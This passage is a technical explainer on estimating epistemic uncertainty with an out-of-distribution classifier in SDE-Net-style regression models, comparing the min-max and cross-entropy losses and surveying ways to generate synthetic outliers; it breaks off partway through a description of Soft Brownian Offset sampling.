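# Estimating epistemic uncertainty with a classifier trained on real and synthetic out-of-distribution data

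## What kind of uncertainty is being estimated?

A neural network for regression takes in measurements and predicts a number, such as tomorrow's wind speed or the load on a motor. Uncertainty estimation adds an error bar that indicates how far the prediction may be from the true value. One way to obtain part of that error bar is to train a second network, a classifier, to distinguish the real training data from artificial data made to differ from it. A high classifier output indicates that the input is unfamiliar, so the method widens the error bar.

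### Noise and ignorance

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021) illustrate the difference in *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning*, a widely used introduction. Watching more coin tosses does not tell anyone whether the next one will come up heads. Someone who wonders whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail also faces two equally likely answers, but can find the right one in a dictionary.

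As a regression example, suppose a network predicts the pressure in a gas tank from the air temperature. It is trained on several thousand readings taken between 0 and 25 °C, with a gauge that scatters by about 2 kilopascals around the true pressure. At 15 °C, where there are many readings, the network can learn the average pressure very closely. The next reading will still miss that average by a kilopascal or two, and another thousand readings would not change this. That scatter is aleatoric uncertainty. There are no readings at 45 °C. The pressure may keep rising as it did below 25 °C, or a relief valve may open at 35 °C and hold it level, and the data fit both possibilities equally well. This uncertainty is epistemic, and a week of readings at around 45 °C would remove most of it.

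The engineer's readings are in-distribution, meaning they come from the probability distribution that produced the training data. An input of 45 °C is out-of-distribution (OOD) because it comes from some other distribution. Strictly, the terms describe where an input came from, not its value, so a reading of 26 °C could be in-distribution or OOD. In practice, people call an input OOD when the training distribution would hardly ever produce it.

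The two kinds of uncertainty require different responses. Gathering more data helps when epistemic uncertainty is high, but when only the noise is high, the engineer needs a better gauge or a larger safety margin. *SDE-Net* (Kong, Sun and Zhang, 2020), the paper from which the classifier method derives, gives the example of active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which data points people should label next. The algorithm should prefer regions with high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty, which it could not identify from a single combined error bar.

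The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. Suppose half the scatter in the tank readings comes from sunshine on the metal and not from the gauge. Adding a light sensor as a second input would account for that half, reducing uncertainty that no number of temperature readings could reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that the two terms have meaning only relative to a fixed choice of inputs, outputs and model family. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, offers its own descriptions as guides for intuition, not as precise mathematical definitions, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in the common usage.

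Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into two kinds. Approximation uncertainty concerns the gap between the trained model and the best model of the same family, which more training data narrows. Model uncertainty concerns the gap between that best model and the truth, which more data does not remove. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relation will be wrong however many readings are taken. In *Delay-SDE-net*, Eggen and Midtfjord (2023) built the version of the classifier method with a separate noise network, and they say their classifier estimates only approximation uncertainty. They argue that the misfit from a wrong model family already shows up in the prediction errors used to learn the noise, so the noise estimate includes it. The classifier therefore estimates only the part of epistemic uncertainty that arises because the training data did not cover some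 region of the inputs.

### Why the prediction carries no warning

An ordinary regression network reports neither kind of uncertainty. It outputs a single number, and training on squared error pushes that number towards the average of the observed values, as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) explain in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. The training loss is a sum of errors over the training points, which all lie between 0 and 25 °C. The network's output at 45 °C therefore doesn't affect the loss, and the data don't favour any particular value there. But the network can still compute an output for any input. At 45 °C it might return 131 kilopascals, in the same format as a prediction at 15 °C based on thousands of readings, so the output gives no warning that the input is unfamiliar.

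Adding a second output for the noise does not solve this problem. The network learns to output a standard deviation from the same readings between 0 and 25 °C, so its value at 45 °C is as much an extrapolation as the pressure. That value may well stay near 2 kilopascals, which would suggest a precise prediction. Mucsányi and colleagues similarly point out that training fits learned confidence scores to the training set and guarantees nothing about unseen inputs.

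The probabilities that a classification network returns don't reliably warn of errors. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that EfficientNet, an image classifier, labelled wrongly with 83 and 88 per cent certainty. Both came from the test set of ImageNet, the benchmark EfficientNet was trained for, so it was overconfident even on images fairly similar to its training data. Kong and colleagues cite earlier work that found "wildly confident" errors on inputs far from the training data.

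### One formula, three networks

The classifier method supplies the missing warning from outside the prediction network. The OOD classifier, written c(x), outputs a number between 0 (in-distribution) and 1 (OOD) for an input x. A constant, σ_e, turns this number into an error bar:

**epistemic standard deviation at x = σ_e · c(x)**

σ_e has the same unit as the prediction because c(x) has no unit, and it is the largest epistemic standard deviation the method can report because c(x) never exceeds 1. If σ_e is 20 kilopascals in the tank example, a classifier output of 0.01 at 15 °C gives an epistemic standard deviation of 0.2 kilopascals, and an output of 0.98 at 45 °C gives 19.6. At 450 °C it could rise only to 20, although the prediction there would deserve far less trust. The formula can therefore separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but it can barely show how far an unfamiliar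 input is from the training data.

A separately learned noise term, σ_a(x), represents the aleatoric uncertainty. It is the standard deviation of the noise at input x, and it can vary with x, which is necessary if the gauge is noisier in frost than in mild weather. The full design has three networks.

| Network | Takes in | Gives out | Learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction network | the input x | the predicted value, or the predicted change since the last value | inputs and observed outcomes |
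| Noise network | the input x | σ_a(x), the standard deviation of the noise | the errors of the prediction network on the training data |
| OOD classifier | the input x | c(x), between 0 and 1 | training inputs and synthetic outliers, without outcomes |

Synthetic outliers are artificial inputs, usually perturbed copies of training inputs, that stand in for OOD data during training. The training loss lowers c on the real inputs and raises it on the synthetic ones, without using any outcomes. In the tank example, the classifier would be trained on temperatures but not pressures, so it can't detect whether the prediction network does well at a given temperature, only whether that temperature resembles those in the training set. *Deep Learning based Uncertainty Decomposition for Real-time Control* (Das, Umlauft and colleagues, 2020) presents a similar detector and more carefully calls it a "proxy"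 for epistemic uncertainty.

The input can consist of several numbers. Eggen and Midtfjord work with time series, and each of their three networks receives the current time and the last few values of the series. Such an input can be unfamiliar even if every value in it is common. For example, a temperature record may contain many days at 5 °C and many at 20 °C, but never the sequence 5, 20, 5, 20 on consecutive days.

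### Small steps with random disturbances

The names SDE-Net and Delay-SDE-net refer to stochastic differential equations, and their vocabulary runs through the literature on the method. The starting point is the residual network, a common architecture in which each layer adds a correction to what it receives:

x_next = x + f(x)

Here x is the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next, and f is the part that training adjusts. If the correction is small, x changes from layer to layer much like a point moving through time, with one layer per time step. For a step of length Δt, the rule becomes x_next = x + f·Δt. As Δt shrinks towards zero, this turns into a differential equation, which gives the rate of change of x at each moment. This kind of network is called a neural ordinary differential equation. It is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output, and there is no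 spread in the output from which to estimate uncertainty.

A neural stochastic differential equation adds a random push at every step:

**x_next = x + f·Δt + g·√Δt·Z**

Z is a random number drawn at each step from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The drift network computes f, the predicted change, and the diffusion network computes g, the size of the random disturbance. With x = 20, f = −1, g = 0.4 and a step of Δt = 0.25, the drift moves x down by 0.25. If Z is 1.5, the disturbance moves x up by 0.4 × √0.25 × 1.5 = 0.3, so x_next is 20.05.

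The square root comes from Brownian motion, a mathematical model of a particle moved at random by collisions with molecules. The variance of the particle's movement equals the time elapsed, and movements over separate intervals are independent, so their variances add. Four steps of length 0.25, each with variance g²·0.25, give a total variance of g², and so do a hundred steps of length 0.01. If the noise were scaled by Δt instead of √Δt, the total variance would shrink toward zero as the steps became finer.

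The kind of uncertainty that the diffusion network g estimates depends on how it is trained, not on this equation. *Deep Neural Networks Inspired by Differential Equations* (2025), a survey, describes the diffusion terms of such models as capturing aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the data. Kong and colleagues use the diffusion term to represent epistemic uncertainty instead. g measures noise when it is fitted to the scatter of the observations, but training it to be small on real inputs and large on artificial outliers makes it measure how unfamiliar an input is.

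### From SDE-Net to the Delay-SDE-net

In SDE-Net the steps are the layers of a network, and the random pushes act on its internal state. The diffusion network receives only the starting point, which is the input after some initial processing, and outputs a sigmoid function (a curve that rises from 0 to 1) times a constant σ_max. Repeated runs end close together for a familiar input, because the pushes are small, and scatter for an unfamiliar one. Kong and colleagues take the variance of the end points as the epistemic uncertainty. The drift side of the model handles the aleatoric part by producing a probability distribution over outcomes instead of a single value. So SDE-Net already contains the product of a constant and a number between 0 and 1, but uses it to set the size of the random pushes, and estimating the epistemic uncertainty still requires repeated runs.

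Eggen and Midtfjord changed the steps to represent time in the series, with one step for each forecast interval, and x to represent the measured quantity itself. They also feed in several past values, the "delay" of the title, because many systems depend on more than their latest state. Time series often alternate between calm and turbulent periods, and they thought SDE-Net focused on detecting OOD data and accounted too little for this changing noise. They therefore split the diffusion network in two, with g = g_a + g_e. The aleatoric network g_a learns from the errors of the trained drift network, and the epistemic network g_e is σ_e times the OOD classifier. Because x is the quantity being forecast, g gives the spread of the forecast directly, without the need to simulate the process.

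Das and colleagues, who came from control engineering, used no differential equation. Their network has shared first layers and separate outputs for the prediction, for the noise, and for a number η(x) between 0 and 1 that corresponds to c(x). They call the added module EpiOut. It has no counterpart to σ_e because they never convert η(x) into the units of the prediction. Their controller, tested on a simulated quadcopter, uses η(x) as the probability of adding a new measurement to the training data, and uses the noise output to adjust how strongly it reacts to deviations. EpiOut shows that the classifier can be used without the stochastic differential equation, which is one way to combine its output with a prediction.

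### The cost of the alternatives

Methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty existed before 2020, but they were criticized mainly for requiring too much computation. A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution over possible values. To make a prediction, the user draws many sets of weights, runs the network with each, and looks at how the results vary. The user must also choose a prior, which is a distribution over the weights before seeing any data. Kong and colleagues object that nobody can interpret millions of weights well enough to choose a sensible prior. Exact calculation is usually infeasible, and they note that approximations requiring less computation may understate the uncertainty.

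An ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty without a prior, by training several networks from different random starting points and measuring how much their predictions differ. In the tank example, the predictions would be similar at 15 °C, where the data constrain them, and would probably diverge at 45 °C. This method requires training several networks, keeping them all in memory and running each one for every prediction. In tests on images of handwritten digits, Kong and colleagues compared SDE-Net, which has 0.28 million parameters, to an ensemble of five networks with 0.58 million each, or about ten times as many in total. Part of this difference arises because the layers of SDE-Net share one set of weights, which is unrelated to how it treats uncertainty.

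The number of runs needed for each prediction matters most when time is short. Das and colleagues had in mind robots that take up to 1,000 measurements per second, which leaves a millisecond for each prediction and its error bar. EpiOut needs a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) and little more memory than an extra layer of neurons. The Delay-SDE-net needs one pass through each of its three networks, while Kong and colleagues ran SDE-Net ten times for each test input. Neural stochastic differential equations usually need such repeated sampling, as *Uncertainty Propagation Networks for Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) notes in proposing a single-pass alternative.

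To estimate uncertainty in a single pass, the classifier has to be trained on examples of unusual inputs, which someone has to create. An ensemble doesn't need these examples, because its members' predictions can differ at 45 °C without any label marking that temperature as unusual.

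## What does the min-max loss teach the classifier?

Training adjusts the OOD classifier to reduce a loss, a single number computed from its outputs on real inputs and synthetic outliers. The choice of loss determines what an output such as 0.3 means. The loss printed by Kong and colleagues and by Eggen and Midtfjord pushes every output towards 0 or 1, whereas binary cross-entropy, which Das and colleagues use, pushes the output towards a probability. The two losses can give very different error bars on the same data.

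### One minimisation

The SDE-Net objective has three terms. The first reduces the prediction error and concerns the drift network. The other two concern the diffusion network g, whose adjustable weights are called θ:

**min over θ of E_in[g(x; θ)] + max over θ of E_out[g(x; θ)]**

E_in is the average over the training inputs, and E_out is the average over the synthetic outliers. Since g is a constant times c, and a constant factor does not change which weights are best, c can replace g in both terms. Eggen and Midtfjord write the formula with c.

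Taken literally, the formula describes two separate tasks with useless solutions. A network that outputs 0 for every input solves the first, and one that outputs 1 for every input solves the second. But there is only one network, and both terms contain the same weights. In the tank example, a change of weights that raises c at 45 °C may also raise it at 20 °C, so training has to trade one term against the other. Maximising a quantity is the same as minimising its negative, so the two terms combine into one loss to minimise:

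**J(θ) = E_in[c(x; θ)] − E_out[c(x; θ)]**

A classifier whose output averages 0.1 on real inputs and 0.8 on outliers has J = −0.7. Perfect separation gives −1, and any constant output gives 0.

In SDE-Net and the Delay-SDE-net, the outliers come from a fixed recipe, so the task is ordinary two-class classification with an unusual loss. The name "min-max" suggests a contest between two networks, as in a generative adversarial network. *UQGAN* (Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann, 2022) does train an image classifier with such a contest. A generator produces artificial examples, and a critic scores how much they resemble real ones. Training adjusts the critic to widen the gap between the scores of real and generated examples, and adjusts the generator to narrow it. A further term steers the generator towards examples that are close to the real data but that the classifier can still distinguish from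 it. The classifier's outliers therefore change as the generator changes.

### SDE-Net's alternating updates

SDE-Net does alternate, but between the prediction part and the diffusion network. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of training inputs and pass it through the first layers, which compress each input into a starting point x₀.
2. Compute g(x₀) once for each input, then move the point through N steps of drift and random disturbance. One random path per input is enough.
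3. Pass the end point through a final layer and compute the prediction error.
4. Adjust the first layers, the drift network and the final layer to reduce that error. Leave the diffusion network as it is.
5. Draw an equally large batch of outliers, and pass both batches through the first layers.
6. Adjust the diffusion network to lower g on the real batch and raise it on the outliers. Leave everything else as it is.

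Step 6 does not change the first layers, so the classifier must use features that were trained for prediction. If the first layers map an outlier and a training input to the same features, the diffusion network cannot separate them, whatever its weights. These features also keep changing while the diffusion network trains on them. The Delay-SDE-net avoids both problems because its classifier uses the raw inputs and trains after the other two networks have finished.

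The algorithm printed for the Delay-SDE-net could mislead anyone who implements it, because the sign of one gradient appears to be reversed. Kong and colleagues update the diffusion network with the gradient of g on real inputs minus the gradient on outliers, which is correct for gradient descent because descent subtracts the gradient from the weights. Eggen and Midtfjord print the difference the other way round, which is correct only if the update adds the gradient. The two other updates in the same listing reduce a loss, so they must subtract it. A program that subtracted all three would train the classifier to give outputs near 1 for familiar inputs, the opposite of what is intended. The objective in their text has the right direction, so the reversal in the listing is probably a slip of notation.

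Kong and colleagues tested how much the two terms contribute by training SDE-Net without them. They used photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as familiar data and pictures of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) as foreign data. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of the house numbers, the full SDE-Net rejected 87.5 per cent of the foreign pictures. Without the two terms it rejected 68.2 per cent, hardly more than the 66.1 per cent of an ordinary network. In this test, nearly all of SDE-Net's advantage came from training on outliers rather than from the random disturbances alone.

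### The best output is a hard label

To find what the loss J rewards, imagine a classifier flexible enough to take any value at each x, independently of its values elsewhere. With p_in and p_out for the probability densities of the training inputs and the outliers, the loss is

**J = ∫ c(x) · [p_in(x) − p_out(x)] dx**

At each x, the output c(x) is multiplied by a fixed number. If that number is positive, the smallest possible c gives the lowest loss, and if it is negative, the largest possible c does. The optimum is therefore

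**c(x) = 1 where p_out(x) > p_in(x), and c(x) = 0 where p_out(x) < p_in(x)**

Where the densities are equal, every value of c gives the same loss. The optimal c depends only on which density is larger, not on how much larger it is. An input where outliers are 1 per cent more common than real data gets the same output as one where they are a thousand times more common.

The same result follows if we label real inputs 0 and outliers 1. The error on a real input is then c, and the error on an outlier is 1 − c. Adding the two averages gives J + 1, so minimising J is the same as minimising the mean absolute error. The single guess that minimises this error is the median label. Suppose 49 real inputs and 51 outliers lie close to some x. Their median label is 1, so the loss is lowest there when c = 1, even though the mean label, 0.51, would be a sensible probability.

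The linear form of the loss also explains why SDE-Net needs an upper limit on g. Without one, training could reduce the loss forever by raising g on the outliers. Kong and colleagues noticed that g could become infinitely large and make training unstable, and introduced the sigmoid function and the constant σ_max for this reason. (How to set the constant is a separate matter.)

A real network only approaches the hard label, because a sigmoid reaches exactly 0 or 1 only when its input is infinite. Training therefore keeps making the transition steeper. Kong and colleagues trained on handwritten digits for 40 passes through the data, with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The limited training and the penalty both limit the steepness, so the network still produces intermediate outputs. But an output of 0.3 partly reflects how long the network trained and how strong the penalty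 was, and training twice as long on the same data might change it to 0.1.

Eggen and Midtfjord describe their classifier's output as the probability that an observation is OOD, but the loss in their paper does not give it that meaning. Published code may minimise a different loss from the one in the paper, so anyone using the code for either model should check which loss it computes before reading c(x) as a probability.

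The hard label also conflicts with an assumption in the theory of SDE-Net. Kong and colleagues prove that their stochastic differential equation has exactly one solution if the drift and diffusion networks are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their outputs cannot change faster than some fixed rate. A jump from 0 to 1 breaks this condition. The equation would still have exactly one solution, because SDE-Net evaluates the diffusion network g only at the starting point and keeps its value constant along the path. But two nearly identical inputs on either side of the jump would receive the smallest and the largest possible uncertainty.

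### Cross-entropy gives a probability

Binary cross-entropy is the standard loss for a classifier with two classes. It charges −ln(1 − c) for a real input and −ln c for an outlier. Both charges are zero for a perfect answer and grow without limit as the output approaches the wrong extreme. Let π be the share of outliers among all the examples in training. The contribution of an input x to the average loss is then

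**−(1 − π) · p_in(x) · ln(1 − c) − π · p_out(x) · ln c**

This expression is lowest where its derivative with respect to c is zero:

(1 − π) · p_in(x) / (1 − c) = π · p_out(x) / c

Solving for c gives the optimum:

**c(x) = π · p_out(x) / [π · p_out(x) + (1 − π) · p_in(x)]**

By Bayes' rule, c(x) is the probability that an example drawn from a mix of real inputs and outliers in the training proportions is an outlier, given that its value is x. If the mix has 49 real inputs and 51 outliers at x, the best output is 0.51.

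Dividing c by 1 − c gives the odds, which have a simpler form:

**c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = [π / (1 − π)] · [p_out(x) / p_in(x)]**

The first factor depends only on the make-up of the training set. The second is the density ratio, which measures how much more common x is among the outliers than among the real data. If π is known, we can divide by the first factor to recover the ratio from the output. The classifier therefore estimates the density ratio without estimating either density separately.

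The ratio's relationship to the training data depends on how the outliers are distributed. If they are spread evenly over a region, p_out is constant there, and c is high exactly where real data are rare. If they are noisy copies of training inputs, as in SDE-Net, p_out is a blurred version of p_in. The ratio then compares the density at x with an average of the density around it, so c can be low even where real data are rare, if they are rarer still in the surrounding area.

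The result is a probability only for the artificial mixture. It does not give the chance that an input in actual use is OOD, which depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur there and what they look like. Oberdiek and colleagues limit their theory in a similar way. They prove that, with unlimited data and under standard assumptions, their classifier's class probabilities approach the true ones, but the proof excludes the generated examples, which violate those assumptions. They rely on experiments to show that adding the examples does no harm.

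### The two losses on a bell curve

An example with one input variable shows how far apart the two optima can be. The training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), and each outlier is a training input plus independent normal noise with variance 4. Variances of independent quantities add, so the outliers follow N(0,5). Kong and colleagues used the same noise variance and, in their regression tests, rescaled every input variable to mean 0 and variance 1.

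The density ratio at x is

p_out(x) / p_in(x) = (1/√5) · exp(0.4 · x²)

At the centre the ratio is 1/√5, or 0.447. With equal shares of real inputs and outliers, the best output under cross-entropy is 0.447 / 1.447 = 0.31. It rises smoothly to 0.94 at x = 3, where the ratio is 16.4.

Under the linear loss, the best output switches from 0 to 1 where the ratio equals 1, at |x| = 1.42. About 16 per cent of the training data lie beyond these two points, and the classifier marks them as OOD with full confidence. It also misses the 47 per cent of outliers that the noise has left between the points. No classifier can avoid such errors, because the two distributions overlap. Cross-entropy shows this overlap through intermediate outputs, whereas the linear loss pushes every output to 0 or 1.

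If σ_e is 20 kilopascals, the linear loss gives an epistemic standard deviation of 0 at x = 1.4 and 20 kilopascals at x = 1.45, while cross-entropy gives about 10 at both. But cross-entropy also gives 6.2 kilopascals at the centre of the data, where the prediction network had the most training examples. Its average output over the training data is 0.40, or 8 kilopascals. These values depend more on the noise in the outliers than on gaps in the training data.

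The example also shows why training with the linear loss does not converge. The best cross-entropy classifier is the sigmoid of 0.4x² − 0.805, which a small network can approximate with moderate weights. Its average output is 0.40 on real inputs and 0.60 on outliers, so its linear loss is −0.20. Multiplying 0.4x² − 0.805 by larger and larger factors keeps the switching point at 1.42 but steepens the curve, and the linear loss falls towards −0.37. Training with the linear loss would therefore move away from the calibrated probabilities even if it started from them.

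### How the share of outliers changes the output

Under cross-entropy, π changes every output, although the data remain the same. The table shows the optima for the example above.

| x | Density ratio p_out/p_in | Linear loss | Cross-entropy, π = 0.1 | Cross-entropy, π = 0.5 | Cross-entropy, π = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
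| 2 | 2.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 16.4 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 269 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The inputs have the same ranking in all three cross-entropy columns, because changing π multiplies all the odds by the same factor. A user who only wants to sort inputs from familiar to unfamiliar can therefore ignore π. But the method computes the error bar by multiplying c by σ_e, so its width depends on the value of c, which changes with π. At the centre of the data, the error bar is more than thirteen times as wide with π = 0.8 as with π = 0.1.

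The share of outliers can easily become large by accident. At its smallest setting, the method Das and colleagues propose leaves 2d outliers for each training point, where d is the number of input variables. Two variables give four outliers per real input, or π = 0.8, and ten variables give π = 0.95. Das and colleagues therefore weight the two classes differently in the loss. Weights that exactly offset the imbalance have the same effect as π = 0.5. In their controller, the output is the probability of storing a new measurement, so a higher output means more measurements are stored. With the outliers of the bell-curve example, the controller would store 64 per cent of measurements at the most familiar point without the weights, and 31 per cent with them.

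A user can also correct the output after training, by multiplying the odds by the ratio of the desired factor π/(1 − π) to the one used in training. Oberdiek and colleagues build such a correction into their model. It has a separate detector for each of n image classes, and the loss gives examples from inside and outside the class equal weight when all classes are equally common. After training, they restore the actual proportions, in which only one image in n belongs to the class. With ten classes, a detector output of 0.9 for "inside" becomes

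(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

Nobody knows in advance what proportion of inputs will be outliers, so whoever trains the classifier has to choose π. The choice works like a prior belief about how common outliers are.

The number of outliers does not affect the optimum of the linear loss as SDE-Net defines it, because J averages over each set separately and weights the two averages equally. If a programmer pools the two sets into one average, the optimum depends on the ratio of outliers to real inputs, and the switch occurs where π · p_out exceeds (1 − π) · p_in. In the example, with four outliers per real input, this holds even at the centre, since 4 × 0.447 is greater than 1. The best classifier under the pooled loss therefore outputs 1 for every input.

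### Correcting a confident mistake

The losses also differ in how strongly they correct errors during training. The classifier's last layer produces an unbounded number z, which the sigmoid function turns into c. The gradient of the loss with respect to z determines how strongly one example affects the weight update. For an outlier, the size of this gradient is c · (1 − c) under the linear loss and 1 − c under cross-entropy.

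| Output c for an outlier | Push under the linear loss | Push under cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (confidently wrong) | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 (confidently right) | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

Under the linear loss, an outlier that the classifier mistakes for real data with 99 per cent confidence produces a gradient no larger than that of an outlier it already recognises. Under cross-entropy, the mistake produces a gradient a hundred times as large. The same applies to a real input that the classifier mistakes for an outlier, with an output near 1. If the classifier outputs values near 0 everywhere early in training, the linear loss provides almost no signal to correct it, and learning can stall for a long time.

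The weak push has the one advantage of making c less sensitive to misleading "outlier" labels, which arise because noisy copies of training inputs often land among the real data. Once the linear loss has brought c close to 0 in such a region, the stray outliers there hardly affect it. Under cross-entropy they keep pulling the output up, which keeps c(0) at 0.31 in the example. This higher output is correct for estimating a density ratio, but unwelcome when the output should be close to zero wherever training data are plentiful.

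### When the two losses agree

The losses disagree only where real inputs and outliers overlap, and the overlap shrinks quickly as the number of input variables grows. If an input has d independent variables, each distributed as in the example, its density ratio is the product of the d single-variable ratios. At the centre, this product is 0.447 for one variable, 0.0003 for ten, and less than 10⁻³¹ for ninety, the number of audio features in the song dataset that Kong and colleagues used for regression.

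With so many variables, even cross-entropy produces nearly hard labels. With ninety variables and equal shares of real and synthetic data, an input whose variables all lie 1.3 standard deviations from their means gets an output of about 0.00001, and one whose variables all lie 1.5 standard deviations away gets 0.9998. Real variables are usually correlated, which makes the transition more gradual, but we should expect a finely graded output mainly when the input has few variables. This suits the low-dimensional control problems that Das and colleagues had in mind better than images.

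Eggen and Midtfjord generate outliers at a minimum distance from every training point, which removes the overlap between outliers and data in any number of dimensions. Both losses then have the same best outputs, 0 on the training inputs and 1 on the outliers. Neither loss determines c where both densities are zero, which includes the gap between the two sets. In the tank example, with readings up to 25 °C and outliers between 30 and 45 °C, the output at 27 °C depends on how the network interpolates, and the output at 450 °C on how it extrapolates.

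## How are the synthetic outliers made?

The method used to make the synthetic outliers determines which inputs the OOD classifier will later mark as unfamiliar. The simplest method adds random noise to training inputs. Others keep adding noise until a point is far enough from the data, scatter candidates around the data and sort them by distance, or train another network to generate the outliers. All of these methods place the outliers close to the data and rely on the same untested step to cover the rest of the input space.

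### Why outliers near the data might be enough

Ideally, the outliers would come from everywhere outside the training data. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, point out that such a distribution is not well defined. It would have to be uniform over an infinite range, and a constant density over that range cannot add up to 1.

Restricting the range makes the distribution proper but leaves too much space to fill. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) showed this with points in a plane in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. Two bell-shaped clouds of points formed the two classes, and a small network was trained to classify these points and to give both classes equal probability on outliers. With 100 outliers scattered over a square with sides of 100 units, the network remained overconfident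 in areas near the clouds. With 100 outliers in a square with sides of 40 units around the data, it was confident only at the clouds and was unsure even in the outer parts of the larger square, where it had seen no outliers.

Lee and colleagues expected that using more outliers in the large square would also have worked. Covering it as densely as the small one takes 625 points. In ten dimensions, the large box has about 9,500 times the volume of the small one, so the same density would take almost a million points.

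They suggested from this example that a network that learns to be uncertain just outside the data will also be uncertain farther out. We call this the boundary hypothesis. They offered it as an intuition, writing that the effect of the boundary "might propagate to the entire out-of-distribution space". Hafner and colleagues adopted it as a working hypothesis for regression, and Das and colleagues based EpiOut on it.

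Nothing in the mathematics guarantees that the hypothesis holds. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Along any straight line away from the data, the unbounded output z of such a network consists of straight pieces, and beyond the last bend it rises, falls or stays level forever. If z is rising as it passes the outliers, it will often keep rising, and c(x) then approaches 1. But it could also bend downwards beyond the last outlier, and the training loss would not change. (Experiments with real outliers come later.)

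### Adding Gaussian noise

Hafner and colleagues make outliers by adding noise to real inputs, which takes one line of code. They copy each input in the current training batch, add an independent random number from a normal distribution to each variable, and label the copy as an outlier. If a variable has categories instead of numbers, such as an airline, they replace the category at random with a certain probability. The idea comes from noise contrastive estimation, a technique for fitting probability models that uses random noise to represent everything that is not data.

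Hafner and colleagues developed the recipe mainly for a Bayesian neural network, which they trained to make widely spread predictions on the noisy inputs. For comparison, they also trained an OOD classifier on noisy copies, two years before SDE-Net. They gave a network an extra output for the probability that an input is OOD, and trained that output with cross-entropy on equal numbers of real and noisy inputs.

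The only setting is the variance of the noise. Hafner and colleagues used 0.5 for an artificial curve with one input variable, and 0.1 for predicting flight delays from eight variables. On the flight data they also tried variances from 0.1 to 1, with both normal and uniform noise. The Bayesian network improved on its counterpart without noisy inputs at every setting. The classifier was more sensitive to the choice of noise. They report that less noise gave it better probabilistic predictions but less accurate point predictions. Their conclusion that the method is robust to the choice of noise therefore applies better to the Bayesian network than to the classifier.

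Kong and colleagues used the same recipe for SDE-Net, with a noise variance of 4 for their two image datasets. (Eggen and Midtfjord say SDE-Net's noise has variance 1, which disagrees with the SDE-Net paper.) Kong and colleagues also mention using a different real dataset as the outliers, but warn that it must be chosen carefully because the network may overfit to it.

With few input variables, many of the noisy copies land among the data, as they did in the bell-curve example. If the readings in the tank example are spread evenly between 0 and 25 °C, their standard deviation is 7.2 °C. Noise with variance 4 in rescaled units then has a standard deviation of 14.4 °C, yet 56 per cent of the copies still fall between 0 and 25 °C. With variance 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.3 °C, and 93 per cent of the copies stay in the range.

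More noise reduces the overlap but moves the remaining outliers away from the boundary, and the hypothesis requires them to be near it. Eggen and Midtfjord found the same overlap when they plotted noisy copies on top of thirty years of stratospheric wind measurements. Das and colleagues object to this way of making outliers because of the overlap.

### The thin shell in many dimensions

With many variables, the overlap disappears and the opposite problem arises. The squared length of the disturbance is the sum of the squared changes in all the variables. If each change has standard deviation σ, each square averages σ², so with d variables the squared length averages dσ². When d is large, the large and small squares mostly offset each other, so the length stays close to σ√d from one copy to the next. The table shows this for σ = 2, the value used in SDE-Net's image experiments.

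| Input variables | Average length of the disturbance | Standard deviation of the length | Share shorter than 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 68% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 39% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 0.02% |
| 90 | 18.9 | 1.4 | practically none |
| 784 | 56.0 | 1.4 | practically none |

The last row is for 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. About 95 per cent of the noisy copies of each image lie between 53 and 59 units from it, forming a thin, hollow shell. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, no two images can be more than 28 units apart, which is the distance between an entirely black image and an entirely white one. Every outlier would then be about twice as far from its original as any possible image is, too far to count as "near the boundary".

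A smaller σ brings the shell closer. With 784 pixels, σ has to be 3/√784, or about 0.11, to make a disturbance about 3 units long. Anyone reusing a noise setting on another dataset therefore has to account for the number of variables. For example, Hafner and colleagues' variance of 0.1 gives a length of about 0.9 with eight variables and almost 9 with 784.

A smaller shell contains the same kind of outlier. Independent noise spreads equally over all directions, so noise of length 56 moves an image only about 2 units in any one direction, such as the direction that turns a 3 into an 8. The noisy copies look like digits covered in speckle. A classifier can recognise them from the differences between neighbouring pixels, without learning anything about the shapes of digits. Hafner and colleagues suggest correlated noise for images, and mention mixup, which blends pairs of training examples.

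### Keeping a minimum distance

The Delay-SDE-net uses a method that prevents outliers from landing among the data. Möller, Botache and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection and Generation using Soft Brownian Offset Sampling and Autoencoders*, developed it for testing the software of self-driving cars. It has two main settings, a minimum distance d⁻ and a step size d⁺, and makes each outlier as follows:

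1. Pick a training point at random.
2. Move it by a random step whose length depends on d⁺.
3. Measure the distance to the nearest point in the whole training set, which need not be the starting point.
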